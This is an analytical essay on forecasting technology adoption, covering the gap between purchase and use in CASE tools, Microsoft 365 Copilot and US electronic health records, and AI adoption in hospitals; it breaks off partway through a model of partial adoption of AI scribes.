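Surveys of what people think of AI can mislead forecasters, because people who doubt the technology may still use it. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) describes a Census Bureau household survey from June 2025. It found that 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the past two months, and 35% lived in one where someone had used it to find information. Only 14% trusted that information. So at least 21% of adults lived in a household that used AI to find information but didn't trust that information.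 A forecaster who treated the 14% as an upper limit on use would have greatly underestimated it.

A person's attitude toward AI is their opinion of it in general, but their decision to adopt it depends on the net benefit of a particular use, including any hassle of checking the result. Someone who distrusts chatbots can still benefit a lot from asking one for a recipe, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to notice. An AI enthusiast may have no task that it would help with, and so be ambivalent about paying for it, or not want it at all.

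Intentions and use differ even more at work, because employers may decide whether their staff use AI. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI in their jobs but only 28% used it daily or weekly. Some occasional users may like AI but rarely need it, while others may dislike it and use it only when their manager insists. Usage figures can't distinguish these groups, although the first is much more likely to respond to a better product.

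A firm without plans to use AI does not necessarily have a low opinion of it, either. Friesen (2026), in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, reports that 52.7% of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI, while the share that did had more than doubled since 2024. Most American firms without plans thought that AI was not applicable to their business, which is different from the scepticism that the headline implies.

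Attitudes matter when they change the effort or benefit of a particular use. Distrust adds little work when results are easy to check, but it can make AI useless for reviewing a contract if the user still has to read every page. A forecaster can use opinion surveys to identify the tasks where people's doubts would add the most work, then check whether people are using AI for those tasks.

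## Separating purchase from use: enterprise software

A firm may buy AI as planned and still hardly use it. Forecasts of enterprise software, which organizations buy for their staff, are especially likely to miss this because they usually predict sales. Analyst firms project how much customers will spend on a product, or what share of companies will buy it. A vendor needs those numbers to plan its sales team, but an economist estimating how much work the software will change needs to know how much employees will use it, because an unused licence saves no time.

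### Tools that firms bought and left on the shelf

In the late 1980s, software departments began buying computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automate parts of designing and writing software. The need for them looked obvious. *CASE Market and Opportunities, 1988-1993* (1988), from the technology forecasting firm INPUT, described systems development as one of the main limits on what organizations could do with computers. INPUT's *The Future of CASE* (1991) extended the forecasts to 1996. The firm sounded less sure in *CASE* (1992), subtitled *Down or Downsized?*, though it described the problem almost as it had in 1988. A forecaster can be right that a problem is large and still be wrong about how many firms will use a particular tool to solve it.

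INPUT sold its research both to software vendors and to companies that used software. Vendors may like large market forecasts, but an inflated one would mislead a company deciding whether to buy, so INPUT's mix of clients isn't enough to tell whether its forecasts were likely to be too high or too low. The terms of the 1992 report also barred clients from sharing it, which made it hard for anyone else to check.

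People who looked at the buyers were more sceptical. In *The Benefits of CASE*, written for members of a research programme run by the consultancy Butler Cox, Jones (1991) concluded that CASE was popular but not yet a success, because most organizations weren't ready to exploit it. In *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, Kemerer (1992) found that organizations tended to adopt the tools in a limited form or abandon much of the technology soon afterwards. In one survey he cites, fewer than 25% of staff used the tools for the early stages of a project. One organization, which may be an extreme case, had left 80–90% of the packages it bought unused.

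Part of Kemerer's explanation is that managers misread the learning curve. Staff work more slowly with an unfamiliar tool until they have practised, so a manager who judges the tool on its first project may give up before its benefits appear. The time lost while learning is a hassle cost, and most of it comes after the purchase.

None of this shows whether INPUT's figures were too high, because INPUT forecast sales and the surveys measured use. A sales forecast can be accurate even if buyers never use the software.

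### Measuring the assimilation gap

In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) drew two curves of cumulative adoption for a given technology, one counting firms when they acquired it and the other when they deployed it. They called the difference between the curves the assimilation gap. The gap widens as firms take longer to deploy what they bought.

They applied this to three technologies that software departments bought:

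- relational databases, which store data in linked tables
- fourth-generation languages, which let programmers do more with fewer lines of code
- CASE tools.

They also developed tests of whether one gap was significantly larger than another and whether a gap was large enough to matter. The gap was very large for CASE and smaller but still significant for the other two.

Relational databases later became standard in business, so a gap between purchase and use doesn't mean that a technology will fail. But a forecaster who sees only purchases can't distinguish a technology that firms are slow to deploy from one that most of them will never deploy. Consider two hypothetical cases in which the same firms buy software at the same time. In the first, every buyer deploys it two years after buying it. In the second, a quarter of buyers deploy it at once and the rest never do.

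| Year | Firms that have bought | Deployed, if everyone takes two years | Deployed, if only a quarter ever do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 15% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | 35% | 5% | 9% |
| 4 | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 75% | 35% | 19% |
| 6 | 80% | 60% | 20% |

In year 4 of both cases, 60% of firms have bought the software and 15% have deployed it. Two years later, deployment is three times as high in the first case as in the second. A Bass curve fitted to purchases would give a ceiling of about 80% in both.

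Grouping firms by year of purchase distinguishes the two cases. In year 4 of the first case, every firm that bought in the first two years has deployed the software and no later buyer has. In the second, a quarter of each year's buyers have deployed it. Fichman and Kemerer recommend that researchers record when firms deployed a technology as well as, or instead of, when they acquired it. They also warn that managers may commit to a product because they think everyone else will inevitably use it.

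### What each buyer has to work out for itself

According to Fichman and Kemerer, a large gap between purchase and use is more likely when a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it (increasing returns to adoption) and is hard to learn (knowledge barriers). Together, these features can give firms a reason to buy early, so that they have the technology that wins out, and to deploy late.

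Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, explained the spread of business computing mainly by knowledge barriers. He argued that firms often know about a complex technology but put off running it themselves until they have the technical know-how. The dominant view had been that firms adopt an innovation when they hear about it from others, which is roughly how imitation works in the Bass model.

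In research on why large companies were slow to replace mainframes with networks of smaller computers, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein used the term "co-invention" for the changes that buyers must make. Customers who buy the same software each have to work out their own way of using it. They must decide, for example, who checks the output and which old steps to drop, and they can't simply copy another firm whose work is different.

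Co-invention can take decades when the technology is physical. Goldschlag points out that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in factories to reach 78% of capacity there. Computers spread faster, but the share of employed American adults who used one at work still took 13 years to rise from about 25% to 50%.

Microsoft seems to expect its AI customers to need help with co-invention. On its July 2026 earnings call, it announced a new organization that will place 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers (Microsoft, 2026). A trial version had completed more than 330 projects over the previous year for only 164 customers, so most buyers were probably doing this work alone or with other advisers.

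The gap can also narrow without any change in the product. *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap* (Mithani and Ravichandran, 2010) simulated firms that learn from each other. At first the gap widened because some firms bought the innovation only because others had. Later it narrowed as know-how spread and some of those firms learned to use it. The gap peaked later for more complex innovations. A simulation can't show how often this happens, but it describes an important kind of marginal user, a firm that buys mostly because its competitors have and may be close to ambivalent about using the software at all.

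### Seats in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, is a useful modern case because Microsoft publishes both the number of paid Copilot seats (licences for one person) and the number of people whose employers already pay for its office software. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft first gave a Copilot seat count in January 2026. Microsoft had 450 million Microsoft 365 business seats at the time, and the table uses that total throughout.

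| Reported | Paid Copilot seats | Share of Microsoft 365 business seats | Annual revenue at the $30 monthly list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | $5.4 billion |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% | $7.2 billion |
| July 2026 | 30 million | 6.7% | $10.8 billion |

The figures in the revenue column are too high. Many customers get 20–40% off, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that specializes in the company. If every customer did, the $10.8 billion figure would fall to between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion. The discounts also suggest that many buyers were not convinced the product was worth $30.

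Other published figures give a very different impression of the same product. On a call in October, Microsoft (2025) announced that more than 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Copilot. It also gave a total of 150 million monthly users for all its Copilots and AI agents, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports. That total includes separate products for programmers and security teams. Three months later, the number of paid seats turned out to be a tenth of that total.

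The count of paid seats can understate use as well as overstate it. Foley notes that it leaves out people who use Copilot Chat, a more basic assistant that comes with some Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Employees could use CASE tools only after a purchase, but they may start using a free AI chatbot long before their employer buys anything. Allen cites early surveys in which a good deal of AI use at work lacked approval from managers or IT departments.

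### How many of the seats are in use

Microsoft hasn't published the share of paid seats in regular use, but its growth rates put an upper limit on that share at the start of 2025. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that during 2025 seats grew by 160%, to 2.6 times their earlier number, and daily users grew tenfold. Even if every seat had a daily user at the end of the year, only 26% (2.6 divided by 10) had one at the start. If half of seats had a daily user at the end, 13% had one at the start.

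This calculation assumes that Microsoft counted daily users only among people with paid seats, and the limit doesn't hold if the count included unpaid users. If the assumption is right, Copilot had a large assimilation gap in its first full year on sale, and the gap then shrank a lot.

Later figures are harder to interpret. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that by October 2026 daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but that Microsoft gave no new user numbers. In July, the company announced that the time customers take to reach "high usage" had fallen from months to days. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active at least once a month, so someone who asks Copilot one question a month counts as active. The claim also doesn't show how many customers reach that level, and the measure excludes those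 that never do.

The number of interactions is an even weaker guide. Microsoft reported that Purview, its compliance software, had audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in the last quarter of 2025. Six months later, it put the total "to date" at over 50 billion. The two figures probably count different things, because otherwise the quarterly number of interactions would have fallen by about half in 2026, while the number of daily users was apparently growing quickly. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) also points out that many of the events are automatic, such as Word producing a summary that the reader may not have asked for.

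In January 2026, more than two years after launch, the product had reached 3% of its possible customers. The number of seats doubled over the next six months. A forecaster in January could easily have concluded that the product was close to its ceiling, but the low uptake was at least partly a sign of slow deployment. The product was also improving. Microsoft reported that user satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters.

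### Whether customers renew

Renewals are a better test of use than first purchases because buyers can change their minds when a subscription ends. A firm that bought 1,000 seats because its competitors did will find out within a year or so whether its staff use them.

It is too early to know whether Copilot customers will keep their seats. At least half of the 30 million seats in July 2026 were less than seven months old, because there had been only 15 million at the end of December. Any of those seats on contracts of a year or longer had not yet come up for renewal. Microsoft also reports net additions (new seats minus cancelled ones), so a quarter with 10 million new seats and no cancellations looks the same as one with 14 million new seats and 4 million cancellations, although the second would be much worse news for a long-range forecast.

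Bundles make renewals harder to interpret. In 2026, Microsoft began selling E7, a suite that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) describes Microsoft's push to sell the suite, and the company says customers have already bought millions of seats. A customer might renew E7 for the security software even if no one used Copilot.

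Usage charges avoid some of these problems because a customer pays more only when someone uses the software. Microsoft is adding them on top of its seat prices, and Millward reports that the number of Copilot customers paying them rose by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Growth in usage revenue is better evidence of use than growth in seats. But forecasters still can't tell from it whether the use was worth the money, and a few heavy users may account for most of the growth.

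### Pilots that reach production

In a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a quarter of the organizations that had piloted an AI tool built or bought for a specific task had put one into production. Of all the organizations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached production. The report is the source of the widely quoted claim that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots fail, but the 95% includes organizations that never ran a pilot.

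The evidence behind those percentages is thin. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 public announcements of AI projects. Five per cent is about three of the 52 organizations or about eight of the 153 leaders, so a few different answers would have changed the result a lot. A project also needed a measurable benefit to count as being in production, which is a stricter test than deployment.

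General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report. About 80% of organizations had explored or piloted them, and nearly 40%, or about half of those, had deployed them. A chatbot needs far less co-invention than a tool that must fit into a claims department's workflow. A forecaster who applied the 5% to every kind of AI would greatly underestimate chatbot use, while using the chatbot rate for specialized tools would lead to an overestimate.

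### How often people use AI once they have it

Frequency of use is better documented, and the Real-Time Population Survey shows how it changed over a year. The 2024 figures below are the 2025 levels minus the annual changes that Allen reports.

| Share of workers | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work at all | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| Used it in the past week | 26.3% | 35.2% |
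| Used it every day of that week | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| Daily users as a share of all users | 29% | 29% |

Nearly 10% of all workers began using AI during the year, net of those who stopped, yet the share of users who used it daily didn't change. If later adopters tend to use a product less, as the first section suggested, existing users must have increased their use enough to compensate. Another national survey that Allen cites, from December 2025, puts the share at a similar 33%.

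Daily use can still mean very little time. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives, 35% used AI for up to an hour in a typical week, and another 29% used it for between one and five hours. A forecast of time saved that assumes AI affects most of the working day would be wrong for most of them.

### From a licence to a changed process

Researchers divide the path from purchase to routine use in different ways. *The Process of Innovation Assimilation by Firms in Different Countries*, a study of internet-based business, uses three stages: initiation, adoption and routinization. Swanson quotes Fichman and Kemerer's remark that any two events along the path could define an assimilation gap. Four stages are enough for judging an AI forecast: bought, deployed, used weekly and built into a process.

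The verb a vendor uses often indicates which stage of adoption a customer has reached. On a single earnings call, Microsoft said that HSBC had "committed to" 200,000 Copilot seats, Procter & Gamble had "purchased" at least 60,000, NHS England was "rolling out" Copilot to 505,000 people, and EY had "deployed" the E7 suite to 400,000. Because these are four different events, adding the numbers would not give a total for commitments, purchases, rollouts or deployments.

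Once the stage is clear, the forecaster needs the share that usually goes on to the next one. The available estimates are rough:

| Step | What the figure covers | Share that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to monthly use | Microsoft's threshold for a successful Copilot customer | More than 80% |
| Any use at work to weekly use | American workers, November 2025 | 86% |
| Any use at work to daily use | American workers, November 2025 | 29% |
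| Pilot to production | Task-specific AI tools, NANDA | About 25% |
| Use in any business function to use in producing goods or services | US firms, autumn 2025 | About 60% |

The last row is only a proxy for building AI into a process. It compares the Census Bureau's narrow question in September 2025 with its broader one in November, and allows for a little growth in between. The first row is a target that some customers reach, so it is closer to an upper limit than an average for ordinary customers.

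Multiplying all five rows together would be meaningless because some describe workers and others describe firms or pilots, but rows about the same kind of user can be combined. Suppose a company buys 1,000 licences and 800 people use them at least monthly. If they behave like American workers in general, about 690 will use AI weekly and 235 daily. A forecaster who applied the time saved by daily users to all 1,000 licences would count more than four times as many daily users as there are.

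That calculation assumes the licence holders resemble people who chose to use AI. Employers made that choice for many licence holders, so the share who become daily users may be lower. But the first employees to get a licence are often the ones whose work suits it best. A company can check this in its own records by comparing employees who got their licences in different months. If each new group is less active than the last was at the same point after getting its licences, the company has probably started buying licences for people who don't want them.

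## Allowing for institutional friction: electronic health records

Employees with a Copilot licence can mostly decide how much to use it. Hospital doctors often can't decide how much to use a new computer system, because it has to fit the hospital's prescribing rules, billing, privacy obligations and other departments. Institutional friction is the delay or cost that comes from an organization's rules, workflows, contracts and approvals. It can make keen users wait years for a system or leave reluctant users with one that somebody else chose.

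Electronic health records (EHRs) in the United States are a good test of how forecasters allow for institutional friction. An EHR keeps a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions on a computer, and should be able to send them to other hospitals and doctors. In the mid-2000s, researchers forecast how quickly EHRs would spread and how much money they could save. Adoption came close to the forecasts once the government paid for it, but the savings did not appear.

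### Two forecasts of adoption

In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, called for paperless records within ten years. Twelve years later, only about 18% of doctors in small practices used EHRs, according to *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians* (Ford, Menachemi and Phillips, 2006). President Bush set another ten-year goal in 2004. Ford and colleagues describe it as universal adoption by 2014, but CBO's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008) describes it as making an EHR available for most Americans, which is much easier to meet.

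RAND, a non-profit research organization, needed an adoption forecast for its study of what EHRs could save. Bower (2005), in *The Diffusion and Value of Healthcare Information Technology*, considered three ways to make one. A statistical model of individual hospitals and practices would have been best, but nobody had the data. Extrapolating from the early years of adoption had proved unreliable for other products. Bower therefore used the adoption curve of another technology.

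Bower started from a survey of when 318 American companies had adopted each of 19 information technologies. Technologies in the survey tended to reach more firms if they were simple, had broad appeal and fitted existing work. They spread faster if they were devices rather than systems, and if their value didn't depend on other people having them. EHRs did badly on most of these points, so Bower expected adoption to rise slowly to a fairly high ceiling, as it had for mainframes, minicomputers, fourth-generation languages and large relational databases. He chose databases as the closest match because they were more recent than the others and, like EHRs, were complex systems holding a lot of data.

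Ford and colleagues used the method that Bower had rejected. They fitted a Bass curve to surveys of small practices from 2001, 2002 and 2003, adjusting the coefficients of innovation and imitation until the curve came within half a percentage point of each year's figure. Their best estimate was that adoption would level off at 90% around 2024. For optimistic and conservative versions, they raised or lowered the survey figures by one standard deviation, less than two points. The resulting range of 87% to 95% reflects differences among the old surveys and doesn't account for how the future might differ from the past. They also warned that adoption might jump if outside pressure increased.

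### Adoption before and after the subsidies

Adoption was still low when Congress acted. CBO's 2008 paper cites a 2006 survey in which 12.4% of office-based doctors used a comprehensive system and another 16.8% used another type. In a 2007 survey, 11% of hospitals had fully implemented an EHR. Several other rich countries had reached adoption rates of 80% or more among doctors, mostly after heavy government subsidies.

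The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the 2009 Recovery Act, brought subsidies to the United States. The Recovery Act set aside $27 billion for them, according to Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings*. The main payments came through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and turned into penalties for anyone who held out:

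| | Office doctors | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from 2011 | Up to $44,000 each over five years, with $18,000 in the first | A base of $2 million a year plus an amount per patient, scaled to the hospital's share of Medicare patients and shrinking over four years |
| Penalties from 2015 | 1% of Medicare fees in 2015, 2% in 2016, 3% in 2017 | Loss of a quarter of the annual rise in Medicare rates in 2015, half in 2016, three-quarters from 2017 |

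Doctors with many Medicaid patients could instead claim up to $63,750 over six years. Medicaid could make the first payment just for adopting, installing or upgrading a certified EHR. To get Medicare payments, or Medicaid payments after the first, doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" by doing specified tasks on the system, such as prescribing electronically. Congress was therefore paying to close the assimilation gap as well as to increase sales.

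The next table shows adoption of electronic health records by hospitals and doctors. The hospital figures come from surveys by the American Hospital Association, and the doctors' figures come from the National Center for Health Statistics. A basic system has a core set of functions, such as clinical notes, medication lists and test results.

| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic system | Office doctors with at least a basic system | Office doctors with any system |
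|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% | 42% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% | 51% |
| 2012 | 44% | 40% | 72% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% | 83% |
| 2015 | 84% | 54% | 87% |

Hospital adoption rose by about 3 percentage points a year before the payments began and by almost 14 points a year afterwards, so the subsidies and penalties probably caused most of the increase. Their effect is harder to detect among doctors. The share of doctors with a basic system rose by five or six points a year both before and after 2011, although the share with any system jumped by 21 points between 2010 and 2012. Some of the money probably went to doctors who would have bought an EHR anyway, which CBO had warned in 2008 would happen with a subsidy.

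RAND's savings estimate assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices would have EHRs after 15 years, or by about 2019. By 2015, hospitals had nearly reached that level, and so had doctors if any system counts. Ford and colleagues' forecast also holds up fairly well. An S-curve that passes through 18% in 2003 and levels off near 90% in 2024 would be at roughly 60% to 75% in 2014, depending on its exact shape. That year, 83% of all office doctors had some kind of system and 51% had a basic one, though small practices tended to lag behind.

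But both forecasts left out the subsidies, so they look more accurate than they were, as does CBO's 2015 projection of marketplace enrolment in 2025. Hospitals might have taken decades to reach 84% if they had kept to their pace before 2011.

RAND modeled subsidies separately and seems to have underestimated their effect. Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi (2005), in *Technical Executive Summary*, explain that nobody knew the price elasticity of demand for EHRs. Assuming an elasticity of −0.5, they estimated that halving the price over five years would raise adoption by an average of only 8.8%. HITECH raised hospital adoption by much more, perhaps because it combined payments with a deadline and a penalty. RAND's advice on how to design incentives was better. Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005), in *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, found that incentives were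 most likely to be cost-effective if they were large, early and brief, which is close to what Congress passed.

In *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*, Bass curves fit the American hospital surveys for 2008 to 2017 very well, and the coefficient of imitation is much larger than for Chinese hospitals. American hospitals may have copied each other more, but a nationwide subsidy with a deadline would produce the same steep curve, so someone who looked only at the adoption data could miss the subsidy altogether. A forecaster who used that coefficient for a technology without a subsidy would greatly overestimate how fast it would spread.

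### How RAND reached $81 billion a year

The savings forecast came from Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, published in 2005. For each kind of saving, the team multiplied four numbers:

$$S_t = s \times B \times N \times (p_t - p_{2004})$$

B is what one provider (a hospital or doctor) spends on a task in a year, s is the share of that spending that an EHR saves, N is the number of providers, and the bracket is the rise in adoption since 2004. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a doctor who spends $7,000 a year on having dictated notes typed up and saves half of it, or $3,500. If there were 500,000 such doctors and adoption rose by 70 percentage points, the country would save about $1.2 billion a year. (Those last two numbers are hypothetical.)

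This is the product from the first section, with s doing most of the work, and it was the hardest number to find. The team took it from published studies and some unpublished reports. At 90% adoption, the savings added up as follows:

| Source of savings | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | 34.7 |
| Nurses' administrative time | 13.7 |
| Drug use outside hospital | 11.0 |
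| Other efficiency savings | 18.0 |
| Fewer harmful drug events in hospital | 1.0 |
| Fewer harmful drug events outside hospital | 3.5 |
| Total | 81.9 |

The $81 billion was a forecast for the fifteenth year, before subtracting the cost of the systems. Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told a Senate committee that net savings would average about $34 billion a year over the whole period. News reports tended to use the larger figure, and Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) called it net.

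Hillestad and colleagues also assumed that providers would connect their systems, use them effectively and change how they delivered care. They wrote that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". When studies found that EHRs saved nothing or raised costs, the team attributed this to poor or unfinished implementation and left those results out of the estimate. Their figure for s therefore describes hospitals and practices where the technology worked.

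The model included a 15% loss of productivity at each doctor's office for three months while staff learned the system, but no loss of clinicians' time after that.

The total seemed modest compared with the gains from computers in other industries. Hillestad and colleagues calculated that productivity gains like those in retail would cut health spending by an average of $346 billion a year, and that gains half as large as those in telecommunications would cut it by $813 billion. They also noted that hotels had invested in computers without large gains. Bower explains that more than half of hotel staff are maids and janitors, whose work computers barely change. This should have worried hospitals, which employ many people in similar jobs.

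### CBO's objections

CBO had to estimate what bills to promote EHRs would cost the government. In 2008 it concluded that RAND's figure was the wrong guide because it measured the technology's potential rather than the likely effect of a law. The RAND team had said openly that it was estimating potential, but that condition was easy to lose once politicians began quoting the number. In *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), CBO's director replied to a letter from RAND and objected in particular to how people had used the study in the policy debate.

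CBO also thought that the estimate was too high even as a measure of potential, for several reasons:

- Leaving out studies with unfavourable results biased the estimate upwards.
- RAND measured savings against adoption in 2004. Some providers would have bought EHRs without any new law, so a law could not take credit for their savings.
- RAND assumed that a shorter hospital stay cuts costs in proportion. If an EHR only speeds up the tests and procedures, the hospital still does them, just earlier in the stay.
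- In a small practice, the person who fetches paper charts usually also answers for appointments and billing. Fetching fewer charts doesn't let the practice employ half a receptionist, and about half of doctors worked in small practices.
- Cheaper care would lead patients to use more of it.

A second study, from the Center for Information Technology Leadership, had also put potential savings at about $80 billion a year, but the match was a coincidence and did not confirm RAND's estimate. RAND mostly counted savings inside hospitals and practices, while the other study left those out and counted only the savings from exchanging data.

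McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, reports that some critics pointed out that RAND's funding came from companies including Cerner, which sells EHRs. CBO's director deliberately did not rely on this criticism. Anyone could see from the published assumptions that the estimate depended on changes nobody had yet made.

### What had happened by 2013

Kellermann and Jones, two RAND researchers who had not worked on the original study, reviewed its conditions one at a time in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (2013). About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic system. The systems mostly couldn't exchange data, and clinicians found them hard to use. Insurers still paid for most care by the service, so providers had little reason to provide less care.

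This was an early test, because RAND had expected the full savings only around 2019. Its schedule implied savings of about $21 billion in the fifth year and $59 billion in the tenth, so perhaps $50 billion in 2013. Adoption was behind that schedule, which explains some of the shortfall. But the other conditions had not been met either, which would have limited savings at any level of adoption. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted by Nextgov, cited evidence that some health systems had spent more after going digital.

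The growth in national health spending, from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion in about eight years, is weaker evidence against savings from EHRs than it looks. A saving of $50 billion would be less than 2% of the later total, and other causes of spending growth could easily hide it. EHRs may also have made care safer without making it cheaper.

One finding suggests that EHRs raised some spending. Conversable Economist's *Why has health information technology been ineffective* (2013) quotes a *New York Times* analysis in which hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, partly because they had changed the billing codes for emergency patients. EHRs made it easier to record, and charge for, everything a doctor did, which benefited hospitals at Medicare's expense. A forecast based only on total savings would have missed that hospitals could gain from a system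 that raised national spending.

Kellermann and Jones defended the 2005 analysis and expected the savings to appear once its conditions were in place. They may be right, but this defense makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. Anyone using a conditional forecast also has to estimate how likely each condition is to hold. For example, three independent conditions that each had a 60% chance of holding would all hold only about 22% of the time.

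### Ambivalence and constraint

Four obstacles explain most of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. In each case, the buyer was ambivalent if a slightly better offer would have changed the decision. If the buyer wanted to adopt but couldn't, or had no say, the obstacle was a constraint, and a small change in price would do little.

**The buyer doesn't receive the savings.** CBO's paper uses the example of duplicate tests. If an EHR shows that a patient has already had a scan, the insurer saves money, the doctor who ordered the second scan gains nothing, and a doctor who would have done the scan in the office loses income. Hospitals can lose income too. *Health Information Technology*, a RAND summary by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005), points out that preventing harmful drug reactions shortens stays, which reduces the hospital's income. A doctor in this position can believe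 that EHRs are good for the country and still have a net benefit close to zero. HITECH's payments acted directly on this ambivalence.

Integrated organizations are an exception. Kaiser Permanente jointly owns its hospitals and health plan and employs its doctors, so it keeps the savings. Such organizations adopted EHRs early, without needing HITECH, which supports this explanation.

**Systems don't exchange data.** Kellermann and Jones compared EHRs to frequent-flyer cards, which tie a customer to one airline. The promise had been something like a bank card that works in any machine. Vendors had little reason to connect to their competitors' products. A hospital couldn't share records on its own, however much it wanted to, and paying each hospital to buy a system didn't remove that constraint.

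Many doctors and nurses complained that documentation in EHRs slowed them down, partly because vendors designed the software for billing and for the managers who bought it. That hassle could tip the decision for doctors who owned their practices and were ambivalent about adopting, but employed clinicians didn't make the decision. Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of about 97% between whether one practice in a health system had an EHR and whether the others did, because the health system decided for all of them.

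A forecast is also more uncertain when ten health systems decide for a thousand practices, because surprises are less likely to cancel out. The same is true when many firms are waiting for the same ruling.

**Small practices face high fixed costs per patient.** A doctor working alone has to choose a system, move the records and train staff just as a large group does, but has fewer patients to spread the cost over. Ford and colleagues add that many early vendors had gone out of business, so a small practice risked paying for a second system. Some of these practices were ambivalent, and others could not manage the disruption. In one survey that CBO cites, 16% of doctors working alone had an EHR, compared with 39% in larger offices.

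HITECH raised the net benefit of having an electronic health record system, which persuaded ambivalent buyers to adopt one and brought adoption in line with the forecast. The law did little to produce the predicted savings because the obstacles to saving money were mostly institutional.

### AI in the same hospitals

Hospitals are now adopting AI through the record systems that HITECH paid for, and sometimes outside them. Predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of deteriorating, is the most established kind. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using it within their EHR, up from 66% in 2023.

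Adoption of predictive AI varies widely among hospitals. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services, reports federal figures of 96% for hospitals with at least 400 beds and 59% for small ones. The rate was 86% for hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% for independent ones. Some small hospitals may have too few patients for a prediction tool to be much use. But the choice of EHR also matters. Among hospitals using the market-leading EHR, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of those using any other. A hospital with a smaller vendor may be limited by a purchase it made ten years ago.

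Counting the hospitals that use any predictive tool also gives little information about how they use it. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose from 43% to 45%. Hospitals keep the gains from better billing, so they have the same incentive as they did with EHRs. A forecaster who assumed equal growth across uses would have overestimated clinical use.

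Forecasts for generative AI have relied more on stated intentions. The *Becker's Hospital Review* article "Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025" describes a 2024 survey in which 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their EHR and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Together these make 56%, but the total would be only 44% if half the plans failed and no other hospital adopted.

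AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. IntuitionLabs cites a 2025 survey of 43 health systems in which all had at least piloted an AI scribe, but only 14%, or about six, had fully deployed one. A forecaster could truthfully report adoption as 100% or 14%, depending on whether pilots count. The survey is small, and a system halfway through a rollout would not count as fully deployed, so the 14% figure is not evidence that the pilots failed.

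Free tools avoid much of this process. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for medical questions, is free to verified American clinicians, and the company claimed in 2025 that more than 40% of the country's physicians used it, though such claims are hard to check. A doctor can start using such a tool on a phone between patients, without a contract, a security review or a link to the EHR. A survey of hospital executives would miss most of this use. Forecasters who expect hospital approvals to slow AI adoption should therefore ask whether the tool needs approval, or at least whether doctors will wait for it.

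Surveys of health care firms suggest that the friction has delayed AI more than it has stopped it. OR Manager's *AI use in healthcare sees rapid uptake in 2025* (2025) summarizes a study of BTOS data in which AI use in health care was nearly flat until the end of 2024 and then rose quickly. A forecast fitted to the flat years would have been far too low. Use in outpatient care rose from 4.6% of firms in 2023 to 8.7% in 2025. By October 2026, under the broader question, 27.6% of health care and social assistance firms used AI, slightly above the average for all firms.

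### The partial adoption trap

Doctors may use an AI tool every day and still not produce the savings that a health service expects. In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) models mathematically how this can happen, using AI scribes in England's National Health Service (NHS) as the main example. An AI scribe saves each doctor some time, but the NHS is counting on clinics to see more patients. A clinic can do that only if the booking system, the administrative staff and everyone else change too, which requires enough doctors to change their appointment patterns.

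In the model, each doctor can reject the tool, use it without changing anything else (partial adoption) or reorganize their work around it (genuine adoption). Their payoffs are

$$\text{partial} = b_P - c_P \qquad \text{genuine} = b_G - c + \alpha\Phi$$

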